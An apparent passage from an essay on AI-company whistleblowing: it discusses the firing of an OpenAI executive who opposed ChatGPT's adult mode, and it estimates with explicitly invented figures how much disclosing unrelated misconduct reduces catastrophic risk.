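In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, opposed the plan. A male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, and OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after she took a leave of absence. She called the allegation "absolutely false" (Thubron, *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*). The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised.

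Sayidali and colleagues describe her as a senior safety executive who had raised child-safety concerns, and point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. The timing fits both retaliation and OpenAI's account, and no public evidence shows which is correct. Her objection would be hard to bring under SB 53 because it did not concern mass death. Section 1102.5 would probably not have covered it either unless she suspected a breach of law.

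In March 2026 OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely, after delaying it twice. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) credits pressure from all three groups. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* relays a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. An advisory council on well-being had also asked the company to reconsider. Beiermeister may have helped stop the product, but so many people opposed it that OpenAI might well have dropped it without her.

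This might give some encouragement to staff who want to stop a dangerous model, because it shows that objections inside OpenAI can work when investors share them. But investors had little to lose from abandoning erotica, whereas they could lose a lot if a new flagship model were delayed. OpenAI was also cutting side projects to concentrate on its main ones, so shelving adult mode may have freed people and computing power for the models that pose most of the catastrophic risk. As far as the public record shows, the dispute didn't change OpenAI's leadership or the law.

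### A well-proved revelation with a small effect

The formula used earlier for disclosures about danger also applies to unrelated misconduct. Suppose an employee proves with emails that executives knew they were training a model on pirated books. The four numbers in this example are invented. There is a 95 per cent chance the claim is true and new to the official who receives it, a 90 per cent chance the official then believes it, and a 50 per cent chance somebody then acts on it. Acting on it would remove 0.5 per cent of the catastrophic risk.

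0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.21%

In the earlier example, the employee who warned about model weights had much weaker evidence, but the warning removed 1.44 per cent of the risk of theft, almost seven times as large a share. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because theft is only one part of catastrophic risk. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the pirated-books example | Catastrophic risk removed |
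|---|---|
| None | 0.21% |
| The official is certain to believe it | 0.24% |
| Somebody is certain to act | 0.43% |
| Half the risk removed returns at a rival | 0.11% |
| Action removes 5% of the risk instead of 0.5% | 2.14% |

Better proof hardly helps, because the claim is already easy to believe. The result depends mostly on whether punishing the company for piracy also changes how it handles dangerous models. For instance, the 0.5 per cent could come from a 5 per cent chance that the scandal brings in more careful leaders, who would then cut the risk by 10 per cent. To remove 1.44 per cent of the risk, that chance would have to be about 34 per cent.

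Exposing unrelated misconduct could reduce catastrophic risk if the executives responsible had also lied about safety, and if the directors had the evidence, a credible successor and enough staff support to remove them and keep the company together. It would also matter more if a court ordered the company to destroy a dangerous model that it could not quickly replace. If a regulator used a copyright investigation to demand safety records, it might find problems more serious than copyright infringement.

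A disclosure's other effects can easily outweigh a small expected benefit. If the leak led managers to exclude safety researchers from important meetings, and this added 0.3 per cent to the risk, the disclosure would raise the risk by about 0.09 per cent overall.

### Misconduct that deserves exposure anyway

None of this is a reason to keep quiet about misconduct. An author whose books a company pirated has a claim to payment whether or not it affects the chance of a catastrophe. An employee whose manager harasses her should be able to report it even if the manager has no say in model launches.

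Ronickher and Rothberg want legal protection for people who reveal harms well below SB 53's threshold, including biased hiring software and damage to children's mental health. They want it because of the harms themselves, so their case would hold even if no AI model could ever cause a disaster. Someone who exposes such a harm should describe it accurately. Officials are more likely to dismiss a complaint that presents a copyright violation as a threat to human survival, and they may take the next warning about a dangerous model less seriously.
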